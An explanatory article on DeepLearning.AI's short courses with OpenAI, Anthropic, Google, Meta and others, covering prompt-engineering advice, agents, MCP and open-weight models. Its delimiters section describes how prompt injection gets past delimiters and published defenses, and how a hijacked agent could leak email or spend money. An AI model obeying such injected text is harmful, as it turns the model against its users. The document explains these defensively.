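# DeepLearning.AI's short courses with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies

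## What are the short courses, and how did they begin?

DeepLearning.AI is an education company that teaches people to build and use artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Andrew Ng founded it and, according to his biography at Coursera, has led it since June 2017. Ng also co-founded Coursera, a large online course platform, and still chaired its board in July 2026, as Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026) reported. Earlier, he directed Stanford University's AI lab, was the founding lead of Google's deep-learning research group, Google Brain, and was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu.

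In its first years, DeepLearning.AI mostly made long courses on the foundations of the field. In April 2023 it added short courses, which combine one to two hours of video lessons with code that learners can run. Staff from a partner company help make or teach most of the short courses, which usually cover something the partner builds. OpenAI was the first partner, followed by Anthropic, Google, Meta and dozens of smaller companies.

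### Models, prompts and APIs

The first short course assumed some programming experience but no knowledge of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model, including the instructions and any material to work on, such as "Summarize this review in one sentence" followed by the review.

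The third term is API, short for application programming interface. Most people know ChatGPT as a window where they type a question and read the answer. An API lets a program send the question instead. The program assembles a prompt and sends it over the internet to the model developer's servers, where the model runs, and gets back text that it can store, check or pass to another step. A shop can use an API to run ten thousand customer reviews through a model overnight. A restaurant's website can use one for a chatbot. Each time a customer writes, the site's code sends the model the conversation so far, along with standing instructions about the menu, and displays the reply.

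### The April 2023 launch

DeepLearning.AI released ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers in late April 2023. Ng taught it with Isa Fulford, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. "Prompt engineering" means writing and refining prompts methodically until a model does a task reliably.

Ng explained the reason for the course in a letter to readers the following week, *New course — ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* (2023). Many people had shared tips for the chat window, often for one-off tasks, but there was little guidance for developers who wanted to build applications through the API. His example was a program that extracts people's names from text. With the older machine-learning approach, a developer had to collect examples, label them by hand, train a model and work out how to run it, which could take weeks. With an LLM's API, Ng wrote, a developer could write a working prompt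 in minutes. His comparison doesn't cover how often the quick version makes mistakes, which matters a good deal once other people depend on it.

The same letter reported over 300,000 sign-ups in under a week, the figure people most often cite for the course. Ng, whose machine-learning classes helped to start the online-course boom, called it the fastest-growing course he had ever taught. The price helped, as *All-New Short Course ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, the company's announcement on its own forum, offered the course free for a limited time. The lack of strong competition also helped. The software blog Global Nerdy, in *Andrew Ng’s “ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers” is free*, recommended the course as far more useful than the endless articles listing chat prompts that everyone "must know".

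DeepLearning.AI ran the new course on its own platform, which was then still in beta. Its earlier courses had typically redirected people to Coursera to register, according to Class Central, a guide to online courses. OpenAI's and Ng's names therefore attracted several hundred thousand registrations to a site that DeepLearning.AI controlled, and the company has released its short courses there ever since.

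### How a short course works

A learner who opens a lesson sees a table of contents, a notebook and a video on one screen. The notebook is a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes explanations with blocks of code and shows each block's output beneath it. It runs in the browser, so the learner doesn't have to install anything.

The teacher explains a technique in the video and runs an example. The learner can then run the same code in the notebook by pressing Shift+Enter, and can complete a whole lesson without writing any code. In his letter, Ng also suggested changing the prompts to see how the output changes, which demands more of the learner. The choice between these approaches probably determines how much a learner gets out of the hour.

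The course page for *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* lists nine video lessons and seven code examples, with a total running time of an hour and a half. The course requires only basic knowledge of the programming language Python. It covers four types of task: summarizing text, inferring things from it (such as whether a review is favorable), transforming it (for instance, by translating it) and expanding a short prompt into a longer text such as an email. It ends with a chatbot that takes pizza orders. Later courses also use short videos and ready-made code, but less is now free. When the company introduced a paid membership, Ng wrote in *Introducing DeepLearning.AI Pro* that all course videos would stay free to view, while the membership would add the hands-on labs, practice questions and certificates.

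On a page for business customers, *Give your team AI skills you can trust*, DeepLearning.AI says that partner engineers and researchers bring "current, real-world practice" and that it "owns instructional design and quality". The page is written to sell subscriptions, and it leaves unclear who decides what a course omits. The choice of teachers gives some idea of how much influence the partners have. The blogger kaeken (2024) summarized the early catalogue course by course in *Learn Generative AI from DeepLearning.AI Short Courses 概要まとめ*. Ng taught two courses with Fulford and one with Harrison Chase, who created LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on LLMs. In most of the others, people from the partner company taught without Ng. The chief technology officer of CircleCI, which sells automated software testing, taught automated testing. A co-founder of Chroma, which makes a database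 for AI applications, taught retrieval with Chroma. A Google Cloud employee taught a method of training models on human preferences, using Google Cloud's tools.

This is useful because the people who build a new tool are often the only ones who know it well in its first months, and a university course would take far longer to appear. The drawback is that a lesson on a general problem tends to focus on one company's solution.

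### The size of the catalogue

kaeken counted 22 short courses in February 2024, less than ten months after the first. By August 2025 there were 82. DeepLearning.AI's catalogue page, *AI Courses*, had 126 entries in late July 2026, of which about 102 were short courses and about 24 were something else. The second group includes multi-course specializations, professional certificates, longer single courses such as Agentic AI, and a few introductions for people who do not program. A handful of entries sit near the line, so the split could move by two or three either way.

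The company added a little over two short courses a month up to February 2024, and more than three a month over the following year and a half. Between August 2025 and July 2026 it added 26, again a little over two a month, and removed six, including both courses on Amazon's Bedrock service and one called Quality and Safety for LLM Applications. It rarely removes courses, however. The 2023 course with OpenAI was still in the catalogue in July 2026, as were lessons on models that their developers had long since replaced.

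DeepLearning.AI has about 100 short courses. The "150+ courses" it advertises covers more than these. *Plans & Pricing* uses the figure for access to the full catalogue, and Ng wrote of "150+ programs", including certificates, in his membership letter. The company's list has only 126 entries, or 132 with the six dropped courses. The company probably counts each course in a specialization separately, while the list gives the whole specialization one entry, but it does not publish its method.

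### Who the partners are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general AI models. They supply a minority of the short courses. The table groups the 82 courses available in August 2025 by partner and counts Google's cloud division as part of Google.

| Partner group | Short courses | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 17 | Google (6), OpenAI (4), Meta (4, one of them shared with the start-up Lamini), Anthropic (3) |
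| Cloud, chip and other large computing companies | 7 | Microsoft (3), Amazon Web Services (2), Qualcomm (1), IBM (1) |
| Tool companies and smaller model developers | 54 | LangChain (6), Hugging Face (5), LlamaIndex (4), and some three dozen others |
| No outside company | 4 | Independent teachers, or DeepLearning.AI itself |

Tool companies, most of them start-ups, therefore supplied about two-thirds of the short courses, and frontier developers about a fifth. LangChain, a tool company, had as many courses as Google and more than OpenAI. Tool companies sell or give away software for building applications around a model, such as databases that find relevant documents, frameworks that link several model calls, and services that test the output. The group also includes MongoDB and Databricks, which are established businesses, and Cohere, Mistral and AI21, which train their own models. Counting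 those last three as frontier developers would raise the frontier share to about a quarter and leave the order of the groups unchanged.

The proportions had changed little by July 2026. At least four of the 26 newer courses teach an Anthropic or Google product, so the frontier developers still account for roughly a fifth. The second group gained Nvidia and the chip maker Cerebras, and lost the two Amazon courses and the IBM one.

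A learner who works through DeepLearning.AI's catalogue will spend more time with LangChain, Hugging Face and LlamaIndex than with OpenAI. The company's marketing gives a different impression because it puts the most famous partners first, for good commercial reasons. The business page names nine partners in its opening lines, and seven of them are frontier developers or cloud and chip companies.

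### What the reach figures measure

DeepLearning.AI and Coursera publish several large numbers about their learners, and these are easy to confuse. The 300,000 figure from 2023 counts sign-ups on DeepLearning.AI's own platform. Signing up takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to watching a course. Within days, people began to confuse signing up with taking the course. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a user who had not yet found time for the course guessed that more than 200,000 people had already "taken" it.

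Coursera also offers the course, as a one-hour "project", and counts its own enrolments. It listed 165,092 for *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* in February 2026 and 171,435 in April, but a copy of the page from June shows only 94,103. The June copy almost certainly shows old data, because its other running totals are also lower than April's, with 1,360 reviews against 2,265 and 8.2 million learners across all of Ng's courses against 9.7 million. The April figure is therefore the better one, but adding it to the 300,000 could count people twice if they registered in both places.

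The "10M+ learners" on the business page appears to cover all of Ng's teaching, not just the short courses, since a biography further down the page credits his AI courses with training over 10 million people. Coursera's figures also suggest this. In April 2026, it listed 9.7 million learners for Ng across 51 courses, while Fulford's two had 215,195, or about 2 percent as many. *DeepLearning.AI Membership*, the page that sells individual subscriptions, lists "7M+ Learners" but also describes instructors as "trusted by over 10 million learners worldwide", without explaining the difference.

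These numbers don't show how many people finish a short course. DeepLearning.AI appears to have published neither that figure nor any test of what the courses teach people to do. For much of the time it has been offered, the first course had little to complete. One learner complained in a Coursera review in May 2024 that it had no assignments, and others wrote in early 2026 that they had received no certificate. The course page now lists one graded assignment for paying members, so the company could presumably report results for that group.

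Learners' ratings are the nearest substitute. In April 2026 the Coursera version averaged 4.7 out of 5, with five stars from 77 percent of reviewers. Those reviewers were about 1 percent of the people enrolled, and they rated how much they liked the course, not whether they could build a working application a month later. Ng has since taken up that question at LearnVector, an education company he founded in 2026. Its website, *A new AI company from Andrew Ng*, describes existing online courses as "one-size-fits-all" and advertises for a learning scientist to measure whether users develop new skills and keep them.

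## What did the first course with OpenAI teach, and has its advice held up?

The core of *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers* is a 17-minute lesson in which Isa Fulford teaches two principles: write clear and specific instructions, and give the model time to think. The later lessons apply these principles to common tasks. The examples use GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, and set its randomness to zero so that the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time.

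### Clear and specific instructions

Fulford warned learners not to confuse a clear prompt with a short one, since a longer prompt often gives the model context it needs. She taught four tactics under this principle. One is to put delimiters, such as triple backticks, quotation marks or XML tags (labels in angle brackets), around the text the model should work on. They separate that text from the instructions. Another is to ask for structured output, such as JSON, a standard format made of labeled fields. A program can load JSON directly into a list or table, which is easier than extracting the same facts from an ordinary paragraph. *Guidelines for Prompting*, a copy of the lesson's notebook, illustrates this with a prompt for three made-up books, each with an ID, title, author and genre.

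The third tactic is to have the model check whether the task fits the text. Fulford's prompt asks for a numbered list of steps, or the words "No steps provided" if the text contains none. The model returns a list for a paragraph about making tea and the fixed reply for a description of a sunny day. Without that option, the model might invent steps. The last tactic is few-shot prompting, which means including examples of the finished task in the prompt. In the notebook, a grandparent explains patience through metaphors about rivers and symphonies, and the model has to explain resilience in the same style.

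### Time to think

The second principle depends on how an LLM writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next token. The model's working can therefore shape its verdict only if the prompt lets it write the working first.

Fulford's first tactic here is to list the steps of a task. Her prompt tells the model to summarize a story about Jack and Jill in one sentence, translate the summary into French, list the names in it, and output JSON with the summary and the number of names. On the first attempt, the model gives the list of names a French heading, which could break a program that looks for an English one. She fixes this by specifying the layout line by line.

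Her second tactic is to make the model solve a problem before it judges someone else's answer. The example is a student's estimate of the first-year cost of a solar installation of x square feet. Land costs $100 per square foot and panels cost $250. Maintenance costs a flat $100,000 plus $10 per square foot. The student wrote 100x for the last item instead of 10x:

- Correct total: 100x + 250x + 100,000 + 10x = 360x + 100,000
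- Student's total: 100x + 250x + 100,000 + 100x = 450x + 100,000

For an installation of 1,000 square feet, the student's formula gives $550,000, which is $90,000 too much, but the model marked it correct. Fulford admitted in the video that she had made the same mistake when she skimmed the answer. Her second prompt told the model to work out its own solution and compare it with the student's before grading. This time the model got 360x + 100,000 and marked the student wrong.

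Some learners have been unable to reproduce that result. In August 2023, Cristina_Dragomir reported in the forum thread *Response I get in the notebook does not match to the video* that the improved prompt still led the model to mark the student's solution correct on repeated runs, although the person who replied ran the same lab and got the right grade. In another thread, *Wrong answer on example*, a learner's output shows the model calculating 360x + 100,000 and then answering "Yes" when asked whether the student's solution was the same. Someone replied that LLMs are weak at math, but the model had done the math correctly and made its mistake when comparing the solutions.

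Nayoneeka_Paul described the same failure in *Incorrect grading in the "Evaluate Student Solution" prompt*. Someone replied that this was expected behavior and suggested running the improved prompt. The learner had probably already done so, because the output included lines about whether the solutions match, which appear only in the improved prompt. OpenAI also changed the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" over time, which may explain why a prompt that worked in the video later failed. The tactic made a correct grade more likely, but a developer would still need to test it on many answers before using it to grade students.

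The lesson ends with hallucinations, Fulford's term for plausible statements that a model makes up. She asked about a made-up toothbrush from a real company and got a realistic product description. For questions about a document, her remedy is to have the model first find relevant quotations and then answer from them. This also lets a person trace the answer to its source.

### Four uses and a pizza chatbot

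The rest of the course covers summarizing, inferring, transforming and expanding text, as well as revising a prompt after looking at its output. *Course*, a list of the notebooks, includes exercises in turning a product fact sheet into marketing copy, summarizing text with a focus on particular topics, and answering each customer's review with a personal email.

Ng's comparison of weeks of work with minutes, in *New course — ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, applies best to inferring tasks, such as extracting names or judging sentiment. The older method needed a separate trained model for each task, while a developer can now switch tasks by rewriting a sentence. But labeled examples were useful for measuring errors as well as training, so a developer who skips labeling has no easy way to find out how often the prompt fails.

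The pizza chatbot at the end of the course shows that a chat program has to send the whole conversation with every call, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The program stores the conversation in a list that starts with the standing instructions and grows with each message and reply. The model can interpret a customer's "make that a large" only because the list includes the earlier request for a pizza.

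Each call is therefore longer than the one before. If the instructions take 300 words and each exchange takes 50, the tenth call contains 750 words before the customer's new message. Developers usually pay by the token, so long conversations cost more, and a very long one exceeds what the model can accept. The design also puts the bot's rules and the customer's words in the same input, which matters for security.

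### Does step-by-step prompting still help?

In December 2024, DeepLearning.AI released *Reasoning with o1*, another short course with OpenAI. Colin Jarvis, OpenAI's head of AI solutions, taught it. The course covers o1, a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The introduction refers back to Fulford's advice to give the model time to think, and describes the best way to prompt o1 as "pretty different from earlier models".

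In *prompting o1*, Jarvis advised dropping phrases such as "think step by step", because o1 already does this without prompting. He asked o1-mini, a smaller version, for a program that outputs chemical codes for the molecules involved in insulin. A prompt with three reasoning steps produced a long answer with repeated explanations, while the answer to a plain request went almost straight to the code. The demonstration did not measure whether the extra instructions also made the answer less accurate. He also said that very specific or nuanced tasks might still need such instructions.

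*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the phrase "Let's think step by step" helps. Three models answered about 1,300 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, a standard test, first with the problem alone and then with the phrase at the start of their answers.

| Model | Problem alone | With the phrase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
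| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general purpose) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points |
| Mathstral-7B (specialized in math) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general purpose, stronger at reasoning) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points |

One of Llama's answers shows why it gained so much from the phrase. The answer began with the wrong number, reached the right one partway through the explanation, and then returned to the wrong one. This resembles the failure in the solar-panel example, and writing the steps first helps to prevent it. Mathstral usually writes out its steps anyway, so the phrase adds little. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of how the best models of 2026 perform.

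Outside math, the advice was weaker from the start. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, pooled results from over 100 papers and added tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that chain of thought (CoT), the research term for step-by-step reasoning, brought large gains mainly on math and logic. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real medical text, such as classifying a diagnosis or extracting medical terms. When the prompt asked for reasoning first instead of only the answer, 82 of the models had lower average scores, including GPT-4o (by 3.5 points) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (by 2.1). The losses were larger where the reasoning was longer and smaller where it stayed close to the medical concepts in the text.

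Most of the uses the course teaches, such as inferring a customer's mood or picking out a topic, are closer to these reading tasks than to arithmetic. But Fulford offered the tactic as a remedy for reasoning errors, so a learner who used it only to fix such errors would have done well.

Other evidence suggests that step-by-step prompts can help even reasoning models. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested seven open reasoning models on six sets of math problems. Step-by-step prompts, with or without worked examples, improved accuracy in 72 percent of cases. Adding only the step-by-step phrase raised the largest model's accuracy from 42.3 to 75.6 percent on one set. However, the models often produced fewer than 30 tokens of thinking under the plain prompt, so the phrase may mostly have triggered reasoning that they were skipping. It also lowered accuracy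 in some cases, and one mid-sized model fell from 36.7 to 3.3 percent on a set of competition problems. In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, a step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from 27.8 to 32.7 percent on hard medical questions.

Developers can now often control a model's thinking time with a setting instead of a written instruction. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better. GPT-5 became more accurate as the researchers raised its thinking budget from low to high, though each increase helped less than the one before. A written instruction to reason first lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 30.0 to 27.4 percent. Fulford's principle that a model needs time to think has therefore held up better than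 the prompt wording she taught.

### Delimiters and prompt injection

The course also wrongly recommended delimiters for security. A prompt injection is text from an outside source that makes a model follow the text's instructions instead of the developer's. For instance, a review that a shop wants to summarize might contain an order to do something else. Fulford called delimiters "a helpful technique to try and avoid prompt injections". She reasoned that the model would recognize everything inside the delimiters as text to summarize and would not obey it.

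Two weeks after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison tested this in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023). He called the course "mostly a really good introduction" and objected only to its treatment of injection, which he found "very misleading". Fulford's example appeared to work when he ran it, but he then wrote two other inputs that made the model abandon the summary. The first used the delimiter marks, which a program could filter out, but the second contained none, so filtering would not have stopped it.

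Delimiters make a model more likely to treat the enclosed text as data, but they can't guarantee it, because instructions, data and the delimiters themselves all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Database programmers had a similar problem with hostile input and largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. An LLM has no such separation, so an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

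Learners found the same weakness in the course forum thread *Prompt injections in Guidelines*. One got around the backticks by adding more of them, and another by adding a plain sentence at the end of the text. Replies suggested removing backticks from the input or choosing a random delimiter each time, but neither would stop the plain sentence. DeepLearning.AI does not appear to have corrected the lesson. The transcript on its platform still recommends delimiters against injection, with no warning.

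More elaborate defenses have also failed against adaptive attacks. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) described an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against injection and related attacks. When they adapted each attack after every failure, they got through most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. Spotlighting, a more developed way of marking untrusted text, was beaten 28 percent of the time by fixed attacks and 99 percent of the time by adaptive ones. Marking may therefore stop a careless attempt, but it offers almost no protection against a persistent attacker.

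Prompt injection can do more harm now that models do more than write summaries. In an agent, a model chooses and takes several steps to finish a task, often using tools. An injected instruction on a web page could lead an agent to leak the user's email or spend money. When OpenAI released a browser with an agent in October 2025, the company's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

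That month Meta published a design rule based on this. It says an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. Willison thought this was the best practical advice available, but pointed out that combining untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta then changed the label on such pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

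Prompt injection was still unsolved in 2026. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a warning from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organization, that it remains an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) described research in which training on more attack examples made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one, which makes it a poor guide to new attacks.

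DeepLearning.AI's own newsletter, The Batch, now treats prompt injection in these terms. *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026) describes how Meta built its personal agent, Muse, on the assumption that a malicious web page will sometimes fool it. Each agent runs on its own isolated virtual machine, and users choose whether it can read from or write to each connected service. These limits reduce what a hijacked agent can reach. Meta has not disclosed how well Muse or its injection detector performs in tests, as The Batch notes, so the strength of the design is hard to judge.

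### Which advice has lasted

Most of the first principle still works. Jarvis kept delimiters and examples in his o1 lesson, though he used delimiters for accuracy and easier troubleshooting. He showed o1 one legal answer that cited the relevant acts, and its next answer included citations on only some points, so he suggested giving two or three examples. Examples are less useful for teaching a capable model how to reason. When Pushkin and colleagues put human-written solutions in the prompt, Mathstral's accuracy fell from 83.8 percent to at most 74.2 percent. They attribute this partly to the model having to match an unfamiliar style.

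Asking for JSON is still sensible, though it can conflict with asking for reasoning. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, found that a reasoning prompt cut the share of valid JSON responses by one small model, Mistral-7B, from 70.4 to 7.3 percent, because the reasoning used up space meant for the answer. Listing the steps of a task, as in the Jack and Jill prompt, is also still useful because it tells the model what to produce, not how to think.

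Routinely adding "think step by step" to a prompt is obsolete as a starting point for reasoning models, although the phrase is worth testing on a hard task or an older model. The claim that delimiters help avoid prompt injection was already misleading when OpenAI and DeepLearning.AI published it. Developers can keep using delimiters to make a prompt clearer, but they need to limit what their program can do when an injection succeeds.

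## What do the later courses teach about applications, agents, open models and safety?

The first course treats a model as something that answers one prompt at a time. Later courses build programs around the model, and then let the model choose what the program does next. Only one of the first 22 short courses in *Courses*, an older DeepLearning.AI list in rough order of release, has "agent" in its title. The company added 27 short courses from *Claude Code: A Highly Agentic Coding Assistant* in August 2025 to the end of July 2026, and 18 of them have "agent" or "agentic" in their titles.

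### Chains of prompts

Fulford and Ng taught together again in *Building Systems with the ChatGPT API*, which OpenAI and DeepLearning.AI released in mid-2023. It shows how to split a job among several model calls and check their inputs and outputs. The main example is a customer-service assistant for an electronics shop. When a customer asks about a camera, the program first screens the message for abuse. One model call then sorts the message by topic, and another picks out the products it mentions. Ordinary code looks up those products, another call uses the product information to write a reply, and a final call checks the reply against that information.

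Splitting the job keeps each prompt short and lets the developer test each step separately. It also costs more and makes the customer wait longer, because one question takes several calls. The final check can fail too, since the model doing the checking may repeat the mistake in the reply.

*LangChain for LLM Application Development*, which Harrison Chase taught with Ng at about the same time, uses LangChain's ready-made parts for this kind of work. They include prompt templates, parsers that turn replies into data, memory for conversations, and components for answering questions about documents. The course also introduces agents, in which the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than following an order fixed by the developer, as in a chain. This lets an agent handle requests the developer didn't plan for.

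An agent also has more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and nothing catches the errors, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This is one reason to take a course such as *Evaluating AI Agents*, which teaches developers to test agents systematically.

### Anthropic's courses on agents

Anthropic's first short course, *Building toward Computer Use with Anthropic*, came out in early 2025. It starts with simple API requests and ends with an agent that operates a computer. The program sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as clicking a certain point, and the program carries it out and sends a new screenshot. This lets an agent use software that has no API, but only if the model reads the screen correctly each time.

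The next course, *MCP: Build Rich-Context AI Apps with Anthropic*, came out on May 14, 2025. Elie Schoppik, Anthropic's head of technical education, taught it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to the course's introduction, MCP grew out of an internal project that let Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, work with files on the user's computer. Anthropic released MCP to everyone in November 2024.

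MCP reduces the number of connections developers have to write. A company with five AI applications and eight data sources might otherwise need 40 custom connections, one for each pair. With MCP, each application has to support the standard once and each source needs one server, for a total of 13 implementations.

The standard has three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host manages the connection to one server. The server is a small program that offers tools (functions to run), resources (data to read) and prompt templates. According to the *MCP* course page, learners build a chatbot that searches for academic papers, move its search functions to a server, and connect the chatbot to that server and others.

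### How a model uses a tool through MCP

One learner's detailed notes on the course, also titled *MCP*, include a request for two papers on physics. The chatbot handles it like this:

1. The chatbot starts the server as a separate program on the same computer, and its client opens a connection.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns two tools, `search_papers` and `extract_info`, with a description of each and the arguments it accepts.
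3. The chatbot sends the user's question and the tool descriptions to Claude. Claude replies with a request to use `search_papers`.
4. The client passes this request to the server, which runs the search, saves the details in a file and returns the papers' ID numbers.
5. The chatbot adds the result to the conversation and calls Claude again. Claude then writes an answer or asks for another tool, such as `extract_info` for each paper.

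Without its routine technical fields, the client's message in step 4 looks roughly like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_papers",
            "arguments": {"topic": "physics", "number_of_results": 2}}}
```

Claude only writes text that names a tool and its arguments, and the developer's code runs the search. The host application can therefore ask the user for permission first. In the lesson *MCP Architecture*, Schoppik asks Claude Desktop what is in a small database and has to approve the tool call before it runs.

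Schoppik explains that this approval depends on the host's interface. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it. According to the learner's notes, the course's own chatbot runs whatever tool Claude requests.

This matters more once learners add two of Anthropic's ready-made servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads and writes files. In a demonstration, the chatbot fetches a page about MCP and saves a summary. The file server can reach only the current folder, which is a sensible limit. But if that folder holds anything private, the chatbot has all three properties in Meta's rule for agents, so a person should supervise it.

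### What has changed since the MCP course

Part of the course was out of date after 14 months. Schoppik tells learners to study the opening handshake, in which client and server exchange details before doing anything else. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project released a version without the handshake. According to the project's post on the release candidate, a remote server under the previous version gave the client a session number that tied it to one copy of the server. Each request now carries the necessary details, so any copy can answer, and a company with many users can spread requests across its machines more easily.

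The new version also deprecates the connection method that the course uses for remote servers, HTTP with server-sent events. Schoppik had warned that a newer method would replace it, but some development kits didn't yet support the newer method when he recorded the lesson. The old method will keep working for at least a year. The `tools/list` and `tools/call` requests remain, so the steps in the physics example are still a good guide to how MCP works.

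The MCP standard has spread widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers is much smaller.

### Coding agents, skills and Google's courses

Schoppik also taught *Claude Code: A Highly Agentic Coding Assistant*, released in August 2025. Learners use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to explore, build and improve software projects. The announcement, *New course! Enroll in Claude Code*, emphasizes that the agent can plan and write code for more than a few minutes with little human input, and that a team can run several copies at once on different parts of a project. The developer's job shifts toward giving clear tasks and reviewing the results. DeepLearning.AI has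 since added *AI Code Review*, made with the company Qodo. Its description in *AI Courses* begins with the problem that AI can write more code than a team can review by hand.

Anthropic's fourth course, *Agent Skills with Anthropic*, came out on January 28, 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *DeepLearning.AI and Anthropic Launch Hands-On Agent Skills Course* (2026). Schoppik was again the instructor. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work, and learners write skills for reviewing code, analyzing data and doing research. The announcement, *New course! Enroll in Agent Skills with Anthropic*, presents skills as a way to avoid explaining the same workflow repeatedly.

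The agent loads a skill only when needed. Suppose a company has 20 skills of 2,000 words each. Putting them all in the prompt would add 40,000 words to every request, while 50-word descriptions would add only 1,000 until the agent opens a skill. Skills are still prompts, so Fulford's 2023 advice to write clear, specific instructions applies to them too.

Google's agent courses teach similar skills with Google's tools. *Building Live Voice Agents with Google's ADK*, from late 2025, teaches how to build voice agents with the Agent Development Kit, from a simple one to a group of agents that produces a podcast. *Gemini CLI: Code & Create with an Open-Source Agent*, released shortly before the Agent Skills course, teaches Google's command-line rival to Claude Code.

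*A2A: The Agent2Agent Protocol*, from 2026, teaches a standard that Google introduced for communication between agents. MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent hand work to another, even if different teams built them with different software. Courses on new standards can become outdated quickly. In 2025, DeepLearning.AI released a course on a similar standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, and had removed it from the catalogue by July 2026.

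### Open-weight models

All the OpenAI and Anthropic courses use models that run on their developer's servers. Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face also teach with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. DeepLearning.AI often calls open-weight models "open-source", although companies often publish the weights without the training data.

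A developer who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer and keep private data there. They can keep using the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers through an API. They can also study the model's internal calculations and retrain it however they like. Some companies offer retraining through an API, but they decide which methods are available and usually keep the resulting weights.

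Meta's courses mostly teach how to use its Llama models. *Prompt Engineering with Llama 2&3*, first released in early 2024, covers prompting and choosing between models. *Introducing Multimodal Llama 3.2*, from later that year, adds images. *Building with Llama 4*, from mid-2025, covers images and very long inputs, and teaches Meta's API as well as the open models. Meta also worked with the start-up Lamini on *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications*, which includes a way to retrain a model to remember facts. *Getting Started with Mistral* introduces both open and commercial models, and shows how to get JSON replies and let a model call the developer's own functions. Much of what these courses teach would work about as well with a closed model.

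Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models, teaches other techniques that require access to a model's weights. Two of its courses cover quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 8 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller versions can fit on an ordinary laptop.

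*Quantization in Depth* teaches linear quantization, which replaces each weight with a whole number and a shared scale. In the symmetric form with 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127. If the largest weight in a group is 0.635, the scale is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.123 becomes 0.123 / 0.005 = 24.6, which rounds to 25. When the model runs, it uses 25 × 0.005 = 0.125, so the error is 0.002. The asymmetric form shifts the range to suit weights that aren't centered on zero. Using a separate scale for each small group of weights reduces the error further but takes a little more space.

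Llama has become less prominent in the catalogue. In July 2026, Meta's newest course was still the one on Llama 4, then about a year old. Newer courses on running open models efficiently, such as *Fast & Efficient LLM Inference with vLLM*, focus on the software that runs the model, and their descriptions do not mention Llama.

### What the courses mean by safety

In spring 2025, nine of DeepLearning.AI's short courses had the topic label "AI Safety". They included *Building Systems with the ChatGPT API*, Anthropic's computer-use course, Meta's course on Llama 2 and 3, and one on building a game. The MCP course, which covers connecting a model to files and the web, did not have the label. Neither did *Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, a late 2023 course with Google Cloud, although it teaches one of the main methods for making models behave as people want.

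That method, RLHF, starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. People choose the better answer in each pair, and developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

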